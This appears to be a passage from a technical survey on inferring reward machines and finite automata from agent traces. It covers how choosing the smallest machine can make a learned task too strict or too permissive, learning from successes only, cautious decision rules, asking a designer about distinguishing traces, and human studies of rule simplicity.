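In a different task, the same kind of learner does recover a prohibition. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* also hides the events, so the learner must work out which cells belong together. In a 4 × 4 warehouse, a robot repeatedly carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids four dangerous cells. More than 150,000 candidate models fit sequences of up to three states, but only 12 fit sequences of up to nine, and those 12 differ only in the names of their nodes and labels.

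With one name fixed, four labels can be renamed in 6 ways, which leaves 2 ways to rename the nodes. The machine therefore has three nodes, one more than it needs to alternate between pickup and drop-off. The learner can probably identify the extra node because the task never ends, so there is no "finished" node whose behaviour could look like the behaviour after a failure.

The original experiments with known events were all small and simulated. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), a later version of the work, adds a robotic arm that moves in continuous space and data from experiments with mice. With such data, the learner has to estimate the action probabilities from a limited number of trajectories, which can add errors.

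### A machine that forgets where the cookie is

In the cases so far, the smallest machine lacked a state that was part of the task the designer specified. An agent that cannot see its whole environment also needs memory to carry out the task, and the smallest machine that predicts its rewards may not provide that memory.

One example is the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and a hallway connects all three. If the agent presses the button again before eating the cookie, a new cookie replaces it.

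The machine's events include "the agent ate a cookie". One state is enough to predict every reward, because the machine outputs 1 on that event and 0 on all others. But an agent with this machine acts the same way in the hallway whether it has just pressed the button, found the blue room empty, or eaten the cookie. It needs to go to a different room in each case.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare this machine with two others, each the product of a different criterion:

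| Criterion | States in the cookie domain | What the states record |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest states that reproduce the rewards | 1 | Nothing |
| Highest reward for the best policy that uses the machine | 3 | Press the button, try the blue room, or try the green room |
| Best prediction of the next observation and reward | 4 | No cookie, a cookie in one of two rooms, a cookie in the green room, or a cookie in the blue room |

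Choosing the machine that earns the most reward matches the agent's goal directly, but the learner would have to compute an optimal policy for each candidate before comparing them. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this too much computation, so they use the criterion based on prediction instead.

They call a machine perfect if its current state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would:

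Pr(next observation, reward | history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action).

"Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning" proves that an optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. It also proves that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can have only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state of the environment. Such a machine can be built with one state for each belief. In the cookie domain, the four states are the four possible beliefs about the cookie.

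Estimating these probabilities for every candidate would also be expensive, especially if the observations are images. The learner therefore uses only the events and asks which ones *can* come next. For each machine state u and event σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of events that have followed σ in state u in the traces. The learner looks for the machine, up to a maximum number of states, that minimises

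Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

summed over all steps in the traces.

From the hallway, for example, the agent can enter the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie in it. The one-state machine has to allow all five possibilities, for a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61 per step. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three are possible: the orange room, the green room with a cookie and the blue room without one. The penalty falls to log 3 ≈ 1.10. These better predictions justify the extra states, although the states don't help predict rewards.

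In the experiments, the learner could use up to ten states and began with 200,000 random steps. It reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in a task where symbols show the agent where to go. In a third task, where the agent needs two keys to reach coffee, one version of the method did much better than the other. Four standard deep reinforcement learning methods made little progress on any task, although they had some memory of past observations. The comparison favoured these four methods, since the researchers reported the best run at each point for them and the median run for their own method.

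This criterion has no penalty for size below the maximum, so it can instead choose a machine that is too large. With 1,000 steps of data from the cookie domain, the lowest average cost was 12.6 under a five-state limit and 6.5 under a ten-state limit. Four states are enough for a perfect machine, so the extra ones were probably fitting coincidences in a small sample. With a million steps, the best costs were almost equal (26,462.6 and 26,461.7), which suggests that the extra states no longer helped.

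The criterion can also miss important distinctions, because it represents only those that change which events can follow. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an invisible force pulls the agent down, and a button turns the force off. The agent should press the button before going for the cookie. A simple perfect machine records whether the force is on, but the learner may not find it, because pressing the button changes only how likely each movement is and the same events remain possible.

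The coffee task has the same problem. Having coffee does not change which events can come next, and neither does breaking a decoration if others remain. Unless some event marks the reward, the designer's four-state machine has no advantage over a one-state machine under this criterion. The criterion suits a learner that needs memory to act, but it does not recover the designer's instructions. Toro Icarte and colleagues agree that the smallest machine consistent with the rewards makes sense when the agent can observe everything.

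Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that existing automata cover only how rewards depend on the past. They add a second kind of automaton, the transition machine, and infer both kinds with one algorithm. With this division, a small reward machine no longer has to serve as the agent's memory of the environment.

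### When the smallest machine is too strict

The smallest machine can also reject what the designer would accept. Suppose the agent must collect coffee and mail, in either order. The letter m stands for picking up the mail. The designer's machine has four states: "nothing", "only coffee", "only mail" and "both". The sample accepts "cm" and rejects the empty word, "c", "m" and "cc".

Three states are enough to fit this sample, but every three-state DFA that fits it rejects "mc". Let the states be S, C and A as before, where c leads from S to C and m leads from C to A. The sample rejects "m", so m leads from S to either S or C. If it leads to S, then "mc" ends in the same state as "c". If it leads to C, then "mc" ends in the same state as "cc". The sample rejects both of those words, so the machine rejects "mc". All 36 three-state machines that fit the sample therefore rule out the simplest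 episode in which mail comes before coffee. If the learner sees "mc" labeled "accept", it needs a fourth state.

A machine that lacks a state can be too permissive or too strict, depending on what the state was for. Without a state for "a decoration is broken", it is too permissive because it can't record the violation, while a machine with no state for "only mail" is too strict because it can't record progress along another route. The difference from the intended task can be much larger when there are more places to visit. If the agent has always visited ten places in the same order, the 11-state machine for that order fits its episodes but accepts only one of the 3,628,800 orders that visit each place once.

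Once a machine has a trap state, it can also forbid harmless events without adding states. Of the 960 four-state coffee machines in which an initial d makes the task fail permanently, 320 also make it fail permanently after an early visit to the office. These 320 machines reject "oco", which the designer accepts, but they have the same number of states as the designer's machine, so a state count ranks them equal.

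One machine can make both kinds of error. All 108 three-state machines that fit the six-word sample accept "d", and each also rejects "coc" or "coo", so an extra coffee or a second visit to the office after a delivery can make a machine reject the trace.

If a machine is too permissive, an agent that keeps learning from true rewards soon refutes it by acting on it, as JIRP does when it breaks a decoration. The agent has no reason to try the episodes that would refute a machine that is too strict, so it may discover that error only through random exploration. In the meantime, it completes the task in a way the designer accepts, perhaps by a longer route.

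An overly strict machine can still make a task impossible. One of the 36 machines ignores any mail that the agent picks up before the coffee. If the agent can pick up the mail only once, and must collect it while passing through the mailroom on the way to the coffee, no episode in that building will satisfy the machine.

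## Cautious alternatives to the fewest states

Some learners are given only successful examples. For instance, an expert's log of deliveries contains no failures, and nobody would deliberately crash a self-driving car to supply a negative example. Minimising states is useless for such data because the smallest machine accepts every word. Two-part codes are one remedy, but the rules in this section instead compare the accepted words directly or use several candidate machines at once.

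### The smallest language under a cap on states

The opposite rule, accepting as few words as possible, also fails because some machine always accepts exactly the observed successes, so the learner would only memorise them. *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko, 2019) combines the two rules. The designer sets a maximum number of states, n. Among the machines with at most n states that accept every observed success, the learner chooses a language-minimal one, meaning that no other machine in this group accepts a strict subset of its words.

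Suppose the learner has seen three successful episodes of the coffee task, "co", "cco" and "oco". The next table shows how the learned machine depends on the cap. Several machines can be language-minimal for the same cap, so each row gives the one that accepts the fewest words of up to 2n − 2 events.

| States allowed (n) | Words accepted, up to 2n − 2 events | What the machine accepts |
|---|---|---|
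| 1 | 1 of 1 | Everything |
| 2 | 3 of 13 | Words that end in an odd number of consecutive o's |
| 3 | 7 of 121 | Words of c's and o's that end in o and never have two o's in a row |
| 4 | 10 of 1,093 | One c or o, then any number of c's, then o |
| 5 | 4 of 9,841 | The three successes and "oo" |
| 6 | 3 of 88,573 | The three successes |

With three or more states, these machines reject every word that contains d, so the learner has found the prohibition without seeing a failure. They represent the rest of the task less accurately. The four-state machine, which is the same size as the designer's, accepts "oo", in which the agent visits the office twice and never fetches coffee. It also rejects "ooco" and any episode that continues after the delivery.

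Another four-state machine is closer to what the designer meant. It allows any number of early office visits, then at least one coffee, then the office. It is also language-minimal, since neither machine's language contains the other's, but it accepts 15 words of up to six events, while the first machine accepts 10. Roy and colleagues note that such ties can occur, and they look for only one of the tied machines.

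If the cap is at least the size of the designer's machine, more successes can be enough to identify the machine's language. Only finitely many languages have a machine within the cap. Once a word accepted by the designer's machine appears in the data, it rules out every candidate that rejects it. The remaining candidates accept everything the designer's machine accepts, so the designer's machine has the smallest language among them. This argument fails without a cap, and Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every DFA from successes alone.

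For the coffee task, five successes ("cco", "oco", "coc", "coo" and "cod") are enough to make the designer's machine language-minimal among machines with up to four states, but a rival machine is also language-minimal. In the rival, an agent that breaks a decoration only loses its coffee, and a delivery stops counting after one more event. The rival accepts 196 words of up to six events, compared with 261 for the designer's machine. A longer success, "cocc", rules out the rival.

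The argument also assumes that every kind of success eventually appears in the traces. If the expert never passes the office on the way to the coffee, a learner with enough states will forbid that route.

### Three ways to find it

Avellaneda and Petrenko's method turns the problem back into learning from positive and negative examples. The set of positive examples stays fixed, and the set of negative examples starts empty. Roy and colleagues describe the loop in detail for temporal formulas. At each round, a solver proposes a candidate that fits both sets, and the algorithm compares it with the best one so far:

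- If the candidate accepts a strict subset of the best one's words, it becomes the new best. A word that only the old one accepted becomes a negative example.
- If the candidate accepts a word that the best one rejects, that word becomes a negative example.
- If both accept the same words, the algorithm discards the candidate.

The best candidate so far rejects every negative example, so any candidate with a smaller language does too. The loop therefore never excludes an improvement, and it stops when the solver finds no more candidates. Its weakness is that many of the candidates it proposes are not improvements.

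The symbolic algorithm of Roy and colleagues starts with the machine that accepts everything, then repeatedly uses a solver to find a consistent machine whose language is a strict subset of the current one's. The solver's formula needs two additional groups of variables. One tracks which pairs of states the old and new machines can reach on the same word, so that the formula can forbid any pair in which only the new machine accepts. The other describes a single word of at most n² events that the old machine accepts and the new one rejects.

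They compared the two methods on 28 samples of 1,000 successes each, drawn from random DFAs with 2 to 10 states. The symbolic algorithm needed on average 0.14 times as many rounds as the other method but took 1.09 times as long.

In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) count the words of up to 2n − 2 events that a machine accepts, instead of comparing languages directly, and look for a consistent machine with the lowest count. Two machines with at most n states and different languages always differ on some word within this limit. If one language is a strict subset of the other, the larger one therefore contains an extra word within the limit and has a higher count, so a machine with the lowest count is language-minimal. A language-minimal machine does not always have the lowest count, as the machine with 15 words showed.

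The words can be counted without listing them. The number of words of length m + 1 that lead to a state is the sum, over all transitions into that state, of the number of words of length m that lead to the transition's source. For the designer's coffee machine, this gives 1, 5, 18, 58 and 179 accepted words of two, three, four, five and six events, which add up to the total of 261.

A learner can then find the lowest count by binary search, asking a solver each time whether some consistent machine accepts at most k words. With three events, this takes at most 11 solver calls for four states and about 30 for ten states. The best known bound on the number of rounds in the symbolic algorithm grows exponentially with n.

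Each question may still be hard. Bordais and Neider proved that deciding whether a consistent machine with a count of at most k exists is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a set of successes, so that a suitable machine exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Some prefixes must lead to different states, because merging them would make the machine accept too many unobserved words, while others must share a state because the machine has too few states to separate them. The result applies to finding the lowest count, but finding any language-minimal machine may be easier.

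Bordais and Neider's method has a better bound, but it was much slower than the symbolic algorithm on the 28 samples from the earlier comparison. They ran it with an integer programming solver that minimises the count directly, and did not test the binary search with a SAT solver. The symbolic algorithm never needed more than about 20 rounds on these samples, so its exponential worst case did not arise.

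Counting was more useful for finding a good starting point. Once the transitions are fixed, the best accepting states are those where the observed successes end. A quick random search can therefore try many transition tables, improve the best ones one transition at a time, and pass the result to the symbolic algorithm. On the ten hardest cases, which took the symbolic algorithm at least 500 seconds, this clearly reduced the total time for three. For two more, the symbolic algorithm ran much faster from the new starting point, but the search for that point used up the time saved. The other five showed no benefit.

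A minimal language is not always strict. Roy and colleagues also learned temporal formulas for 12 common patterns, using 10,000 successes for each. With their faster method, the learned formula was at least as strict as the original for only five of the patterns. The method was inexact because it compared formulas only on words of up to eight events. The theoretical limit on word length for formulas of size n is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is far too long to check.

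### Transitions that no trace uses

A language-minimal machine with a trap state in effect forbids whatever no successful episode has done. If no observed success uses a transition, redirecting it to the trap can only remove words from the language, so the language-minimal machine accepts no word that uses that transition. If a building has 20 kinds of event and the successes contain three of them, the agent must avoid the other 17, including harmless ones such as a phone ringing.

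Other learners also need a rule for unused transitions, although papers may present it only as a detail of notation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who learn from demonstrations, treat a missing transition as a self-loop, so an unseen event does not change the state. Xu and colleagues use two conventions in one paper. Their hand-drawn reward machine for a self-driving car treats undrawn transitions as self-loops with reward 0, while their greedy learner sends unused transitions to a sink state whose output is "fixed but arbitrary".

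In the coffee task, that arbitrary output can decide what the agent does. The three transitions that the greedy learner leaves undefined there are a broken decoration before the coffee, a broken decoration while carrying it, and a second coffee. The three ways to fill them in compare with the designer's machine as follows:

| Rule for missing transitions | Broken decoration | Second coffee |
|---|---|---|
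| Self-loop with reward 0 | No effect | No effect |
| Sink that always gives 0 | Task lost | Task lost |
| Sink that always gives 1 | Reward at every later step | Reward at every later step |
| *Designer's machine* | Task lost | No effect |

All three rules fit the traces, but none matches the designer's machine. The self-loop matches it on the coffee but differs on the decorations, while the sink with output 0 matches it on the decorations but differs on the coffee. If the sink outputs 1, the agent heads for whichever decoration or second coffee it can reach soonest.

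As with other permissive and strict machines, the agent soon refutes the sink with output 1 by acting on it, but has no reason to test the sink with output 0.

### A short route over a decoration

The reward lost to each error depends on the building. Suppose the agent has the coffee and can reach the office in six steps by walking over a decoration and breaking it, which happens in no trace, or in ten steps by going around it. A delivery gives a reward of 1, and each step multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.9. The short route is then worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and the detour 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

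An agent whose machine ignores d compares 0.531 with 0.349 and crosses the decoration. An agent whose machine sends d to a trap expects nothing from the short route and takes the detour. What they actually earn depends on what the designer meant:

| Agent's choice | Designer forbids breaking decorations | Designer does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0.531 |
| Detour | 0.349 | 0.349 |

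The permissive machine costs the agent 0.349 if decorations matter, plus the damage. The cautious machine costs it 0.183 if they do not.

Let p be the probability that the designer forbids breaking decorations, and K the cost of the damage in the same units as the reward. The short route has the higher expected value when

p × (0.531 + K) < 0.183.

If breaking a decoration carries no penalty beyond the lost reward (K = 0), the agent should cross whenever p is below 34%. A penalty equal to the reward for one delivery lowers the threshold to 12%, and one ten times as large lowers it to 1.7%. With K = 0, a detour one step longer than the short route is worth taking if p exceeds 10%, but one 20 steps longer is worth taking only if p exceeds 88%. If there is no other route, the cautious agent never delivers anything.

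A preference for few states implies a value of p. The table code favored the three-state machine that ignores d over the designer's machine by odds of about 6,800 to 1. If those are the only two candidates, the agent should take the detour only if breaking a decoration is worse than losing about 1,240 deliveries. Few designers who choose the smallest machine intend that judgment.

The comparison also changes if the agent receives true rewards and keeps learning. The permissive agent then makes its error once and loses 0.349 + K. The cautious agent loses 0.183 in every episode until it happens to cross a decoration. The cautious agent has lost more after two episodes if K = 0, and after 57 if K = 10. This favours trying the short route when the damage is small, and avoiding it when the damage is large or irreversible.

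An expert's behaviour can provide evidence about p. As in DISS, an expert passing up a shortcut suggests a prohibition. Suppose an expert picks between the two routes here with probability proportional to e^(10Q), where Q is the value of the route. An expert who doesn't mind decorations takes the detour 14% of the time, and one who must avoid them takes it 97% of the time. Each observed detour therefore multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 7, so five detours outweigh odds of 6,800 to 1 against one.

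### Acting on several machines at once

An agent can keep several machines that fit the traces, rather than commit to one, and choose a route by its value under all of them.

One option is to maximise the worst-case value over a set of candidate machines. If the set contains the machine that ignores d and the one that forbids it, the short route is worth 0 at worst and the detour 0.349, so the agent takes the detour whatever the value of p. The set needs some limit, because if machines of any size are allowed, some machine accepts only the observed successes, and the agent can do no better than repeat one of them. In a building where the agent cannot repeat an observed success, every route has a worst case of 0 and the rule cannot choose between them.

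A milder option is to penalize disagreement between the machines by scoring each route as its average value minus λ times the standard deviation. With a 10% weight on the machine that forbids d, the short route has an average of 0.478 and a standard deviation of 0.159. The detour's value is 0.349 under both machines, so its standard deviation is zero. The agent takes the detour if λ is above 0.81. The designer must choose λ, which has much the same role as K.

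Averaging without a penalty can make the agent reckless. Of the 1,458 smallest machines for the four coffee labels, a third accept "d" on its own. If the agent weighs the machines equally and a decoration is one step away, breaking it is worth at least 0.9/3 = 0.3. All 1,458 machines accept a safe delivery, but one that takes 12 steps is worth only 0.282.

Both cautious rules depend on which machines are in the set. All 108 of the smallest machines for the six-word sample in the previous section accept "d", so the disagreement penalty is zero and the worst case for breaking a decoration is a full reward. An agent that considered only those machines would break a decoration under either rule. The disagreement shows up only if the set also contains larger machines, such as the designer's four-state one.

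### Asking about a distinguishing trace

When two machines disagree, the designer can settle the question. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a simple procedure, which they call a folk algorithm, for turning any solver that finds small consistent DFAs into one that asks questions:

1. Find two of the smallest DFAs that fit the current labels.
2. Pick a word that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
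3. Ask whether the word is acceptable, and add the answer to the labels. If the answer is "unsure", add nothing.
4. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out, then return a smallest consistent DFA.

The questions need not be long. By the bound that Bordais and Neider use, two different DFAs with at most four states always differ on some word of six events or fewer. For the four coffee labels, "dco" is a good opening question because 918 of the 1,458 smallest machines accept it and 540 reject it. Even if every question halved the number of remaining machines, it would take 11 questions to get from 1,458 to one. The designer's machine is not among them, so true answers eventually rule out all the three-state machines and the solver moves on to four states.

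Questions to a designer can also replace the episodes in which the agent has to break a decoration and then deliver the coffee anyway, because the designer can label those sequences without the agent carrying them out.

In experiments with a language model in place of the designer, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared this procedure with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a DFA by asking questions. The version that looked for disagreements between small DFAs did as well as L* or better in every setting. L* asks about words to determine individual transitions, many of which make no difference to the task, and each extra question is another chance for a wrong answer. A designer's time is also limited, so it makes sense to ask only about words that the environment can produce and that would change what the agent does.

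Allowing the model to answer "unsure" also improved the results, especially for L*. When it had to choose between yes and no, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. Because the solver treats every label as certain, a single wrong one excludes the designer's machine from all later rounds.

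## What people find simple

A learner could also break ties by copying the preferences of the person who set the task. Simplicity can be measured by counting states, bits or accepted words, but a designer who calls a task simple may mean something else. Psychologists have measured what people find simple by showing them examples of an unfamiliar rule and recording how well they learn it.

### Short formulas are easier to learn

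In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) tested whether a rule is harder to learn when its shortest description is longer. Participants saw drawings of amoebas with three or four two-valued features, such as the shape and size of the nuclei. One screen showed every member and non-member of a made-up species for 10 to 20 seconds, and participants then classified all the amoebas from memory. Each of the 215 participants worked on one of six families of rules. Together, the families contained 41 logically distinct types, which cover every rule with three or four features and two to four members.

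The measure of length was Boolean complexity, the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula, counting repeats. "Coffee or tea" has complexity 2. "Exactly one of coffee and tea" has complexity 4 because each drink must appear twice in the formula. Performance fell as complexity rose.

Six of the types come from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, and divide eight objects with three features into four members and four non-members. People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI. The lengths of Feldman's formulas give the same order. But Feldman shortened the formulas with heuristic methods, and two of them can be shorter still:

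| Type | An object is a member if | Literals in Feldman's formula | Fewest possible literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The first feature is absent | 1 | 1 |
| II | The first two features are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 |
| III | The first feature is absent (when the third is absent) or the second is absent (when the third is present) | 6 | 4 |
| IV | At most one feature is present | 6 | 5 |
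| V | The first feature is absent and the other two are not both present, or all three are present | 6 | 6 |
| VI | An even number of features is present | 10 | 10 |

When each type is described with the fewest possible literals, the number of literals matches human difficulty less closely. Types II and III need the same number, although people find type II easier, and the number varies across types III to V, which people find about equally hard. The easiest and hardest types stay the same.

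Counting states matches people's order less well. Suppose a DFA reads the three features as a word of three events. Type VI needs only two states, because the DFA tracks whether the number of features present so far is even. Type I needs two states if the relevant feature comes last and three otherwise, because the DFA must remember that feature while it reads the rest. So a state count never ranks type I, the easiest for people, as simpler than type VI, the hardest. Feldman's participants saw all the features at once, and they might have found type VI easier if they had seen the features one at a time.

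Boolean complexity and which group had the name together accounted for about half of the variation in performance, and Feldman attributed the rest to unknown strategies. People did better when the smaller group was called "the species" than when the larger one was. This would explain an older finding that "red and square" is easier to learn than "red or square", although both have two literals. "Red and square" describes the smaller group, since it fits one of the four possible combinations of the two features, while "red or square" fits three.

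Counting states cannot capture that preference, because swapping a DFA's accepting and rejecting states reverses every label without changing the number of states. The cautious rules in the previous section tend in the same direction as people's preference, since they favour tasks that few words satisfy.

### Predicting how people will label new cases

Boolean complexity ranks rules by difficulty but does not predict how a person will classify an object they have not seen. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) predicts these classifications with a Bayesian model called Rational Rules. The model's grammar generates rules made of alternatives joined by "or", each a list of feature values joined by "and". Every step in building a rule has a probability, so longer rules are less probable.

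The model averages over possible values of these probabilities, which also makes it favour rules that repeat a feature. In an example with four features, a rule with one literal has a prior probability of 1.7 × 10⁻³. A rule with four literals on four different features has 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, while a similar rule that uses one feature twice has 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly three times as much. The equivalent for automata would be a preference for machines that react to few kinds of event, which a state count doesn't measure.

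The model also allows rules that mislabel some examples, but it divides a rule's probability by eᵇ for each mislabeled example, where b is a parameter that the researchers fit to the data. With b = 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for types I to VI, which matches the order of difficulty for people.

In most of the classic experiments, participants see at least half of the possible objects. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran a test with amoebas that had seven features, giving 128 possible objects. In each run, a participant saw three to six members of a category and two non-members, chosen at random, and then classified all 128 objects. There were 47 students and 140 runs. With its parameters fixed in advance, the model gave a participant's full set of answers an average log-likelihood of −54, compared with −89 for guessing. Most participants seemed to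 rely on only one or two of the seven features.

Participants did not always choose a rule that fitted the examples. In one run, "feature 1 is present" was correct for all five training examples, but the participant's answers agreed 97% of the time with "feature 5 is absent". That rule mislabels one of the five, so a learner that requires consistency would reject it. Goodman and colleagues explain such cases by assuming that each person settles on one rule, drawn at random according to its posterior probability. If so, two people who watch the same episodes may infer different tasks.

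### Which building blocks people use

A formula's length depends on the operations available. "Exactly one of coffee and tea" takes four literals with "and", "or" and "not", but only two if "exactly one of" is a basic operation. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence to find out which operations people use. If people find short rules easier, each set of basic operations predicts a different pattern of mistakes, and researchers can compare those patterns with people's actual answers.

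Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. On each trial, they saw a set of one to five shapes, said which ones were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. Each participant saw up to 25 sets per concept. The experiment tested 1,596 people, recruited online, on 108 concepts ranging from "blue" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object". Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing at the right base rate.

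Each concept had two sequences of sets. The researchers fitted each grammar's weights to the answers on one sequence, then used the grammar to predict the answers on the second. The table shows some results for concepts that need only Boolean logic. The middle column shows how far each grammar's log-likelihood on the second sequence fell below that of the best grammar.

| Building blocks | Shortfall | Variance in answers explained |
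|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 130 | 87% |
| Only "not both" (NAND) | 519 | 84% |
| The first set, with no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 7,338 | 55% |

NAND can express every Boolean rule on its own, so a logician would call it the simplest set of operations, but it fitted people worse than the richer sets. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that people use a rich set of operations. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against NAND, because a paired statistical test found no significant difference between the first two rows. The preference for short rules had the largest effect among the grammars, and removing it worsened the fit more than five times as much as replacing all the operations with NAND.

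For concepts that relate objects to one another, the best grammar added "there is", "for all" and "at most one". Adding ways to generalise over properties, as in "all the objects share some colour", made the predictions worse. The best grammar explained only 66% of the variance in answers on the full set of concepts.

Many participants never learned the harder concepts and kept making systematic mistakes until the end. When the concept was "blue, and another object has the same shape", they may have learned just "blue", which usually gives the right answer. This resembles a smallest machine that lacks a state because the data rarely require it.

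### Remembering a sequence

Unlike the amoebas and shapes, the events a task automaton reads come in a sequence. The nearest laboratory equivalent is memory for sequences of two kinds of sound or image. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, propose that people store such a sequence as a short program built from nested repetitions and alternations. Participants heard or saw the same sequence repeatedly and tried to notice occasional changes to it. When a sequence had a longer program, it seemed more complex to participants and they were worse at detecting changes to it. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, looked for signs of the same compression in the brain.

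A DFA's state count does not reflect repetition within a single word. A DFA that accepts only "abababab" needs ten states, nine to follow the word and one trap. A DFA that accepts only "abbabaab" also needs ten, although the first word is just "ab" four times. A DFA can count repetitions only by using separate states for each one, whereas accepting any number of repetitions of "ab" takes only three states in total. If designers think in terms of "do this four times", choosing the automaton with the fewest states would favour tasks with unlimited repetition over the ones they mean.

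These experiments test memory for a single sequence, though, while a task is a set of acceptable sequences. They suggest which patterns people find natural in a sequence, but not which sets of sequences people find natural.

### Reading and writing formal specifications

A designer can also write the task as a formula or check one that a learner has proposed, but people often make mistakes with both. Over about two years, Ben Greenman and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers and students understand linear temporal logic. Participants translated between formulas and English, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula. They made the most mistakes when writing formulas.

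Two of the mistakes in the researchers' catalogue would change an agent's task. The first is leaving out "always", written G. A designer may write c → F o to mean that whenever the agent picks up coffee, it later reaches the office. Without G in front, the formula applies only to the first step, so any episode that starts with a different event satisfies it, even if the agent only breaks decorations.

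The second mistake is to read φ U ψ as if ψ never had to happen. The designer's coffee task is ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)). A designer who makes this mistake would think that an agent that stands still satisfies the formula, and so would reject the correct formula as too lax. A 2024 follow-up on logic over finite traces found mistakes even among experts.

Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2023) asked 62 people whether a specification would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. Each specification was a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, a related language for continuous signals. Accuracy averaged 45%. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they did better on valid ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

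This tendency to approve weakens the argument that a designer will notice a wrong machine by reading it. The study used logical constraints, and a four-state table may be easier to check, but the same tendency could affect that check too. Asking the designer whether a concrete episode such as "dco" counts as success avoids the translation step where Greenman's participants made the most mistakes.

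### What the experiments leave out

In all the rule-learning experiments above, participants saw non-members as well as members. Feldman showed every non-member on the same screen as the members. Goodman and colleagues always included two, to give participants a sense of the members' range. By contrast, an expert who demonstrates the coffee task usually shows only successes, and walks around the decorations without mentioning them.

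People supply such prohibitions from what they know about the world, but the experiments were designed so that this knowledge would not help. The researchers randomly assigned shapes, colours and other features to their roles in each rule, so that no participant could guess a rule from the meaning of its parts. This makes the results about logical form cleaner, but a prior fitted to these data would not distinguish breaking a decoration from hearing a phone ring.

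Asking people to describe the rule may not help either. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants what "wudsy" meant and found the answers extremely hard to analyse. Some participants had learned a concept that covers only a single tallest object and others had learned one that includes objects tied for tallest, but both groups wrote "tallest". A designer's description of a task can be ambiguous in the same way.

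### Amoebas and agents

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on Feldman's paper, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it might extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002) partly answered this in *Categorization Under Complexity*, where they tested regular and highly irregular categories defined on two dimensions. They found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned the categories. But the best grammars of Piantadosi and colleagues explained 88% of the variance for Boolean concepts and only 66% once relations were included. Tasks for agents add time, consequences and background knowledge, so the fit may fall further.

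Unlike a designer, who chooses the task, the participants learned rules that someone else had chosen. Designers may set tasks that others would find hard to learn from examples, and an office safety rule may have many exceptions because the building has many special cases.

The condition on an edge of a symbolic automaton, such as "coffee and not decoration", is a Boolean concept of the kind Feldman tested, and a state count does not measure its complexity. The experiments support choosing the condition with the fewest literals, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do when they use the number of rules to break ties. They are much less useful for deciding how many states a task should have or how its steps should be ordered. But a state count is no better supported, since it does not match what people find simple for types I and VI.

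### Fitting a prior to human judgements

The method of Piantadosi and colleagues could be adapted to task automata in five steps:

1. Choose building blocks for tasks, such as "do x", "x before y", "never z", "no z until y" and "x or y", and give each an adjustable weight. The weights determine the prior probability of every task built from them.
2. Show participants a few labelled episodes from each of many tasks, and ask them to label new ones. Include episodes that an expert would never produce.
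3. For a given set of weights, calculate the posterior over tasks after the episodes each participant has seen. The predicted share of "accept" answers is the total posterior probability of the tasks that accept the episode, adjusted for careless answers.
4. Change the weights until the predictions match the answers, then test them on tasks that played no part in the fitting.
5. Convert each possible task into its smallest DFA. Add up the prior probabilities of all the descriptions that give the same DFA, multiply by the likelihood of the agent's traces, and choose the most probable DFA.

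Consider a single question about the coffee task. Participants learn that "co" succeeds and that "c" and "o" fail, and the experimenter then asks about "dco". Suppose only two tasks are possible, one that ignores broken decorations and one that forbids them, and that 10% of answers are careless and come out reversed. If a share w of the participants has the stricter task in mind, the expected share who answer "fail" is

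0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

If 70 of 100 participants answer "fail", then w is 0.75, so the prior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the prohibition. The table code gives odds of about 6,800 to 1 against it. To match people's answers, a designer would have to add 14.3 bits in favour of the prohibition.

A probability of 75% is also well above the 34% at which the agent in the earlier example should take the detour, even if the damage carries no penalty. The remaining 25% still matters because the agent serves one designer, not the average participant, so it is worth asking that designer.

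The fit would take a lot of computing. One run on the Boolean concepts alone took Piantadosi and colleagues about 50 processor-days, even though they kept only the most probable rules for each concept instead of searching the infinite set. Checking a rule for automata would also require running it on every episode. The same held-out test could then compare the fitted prior with the table code and with a plain state count, which would directly measure how well "fewest states" predicts what people take a task to be.

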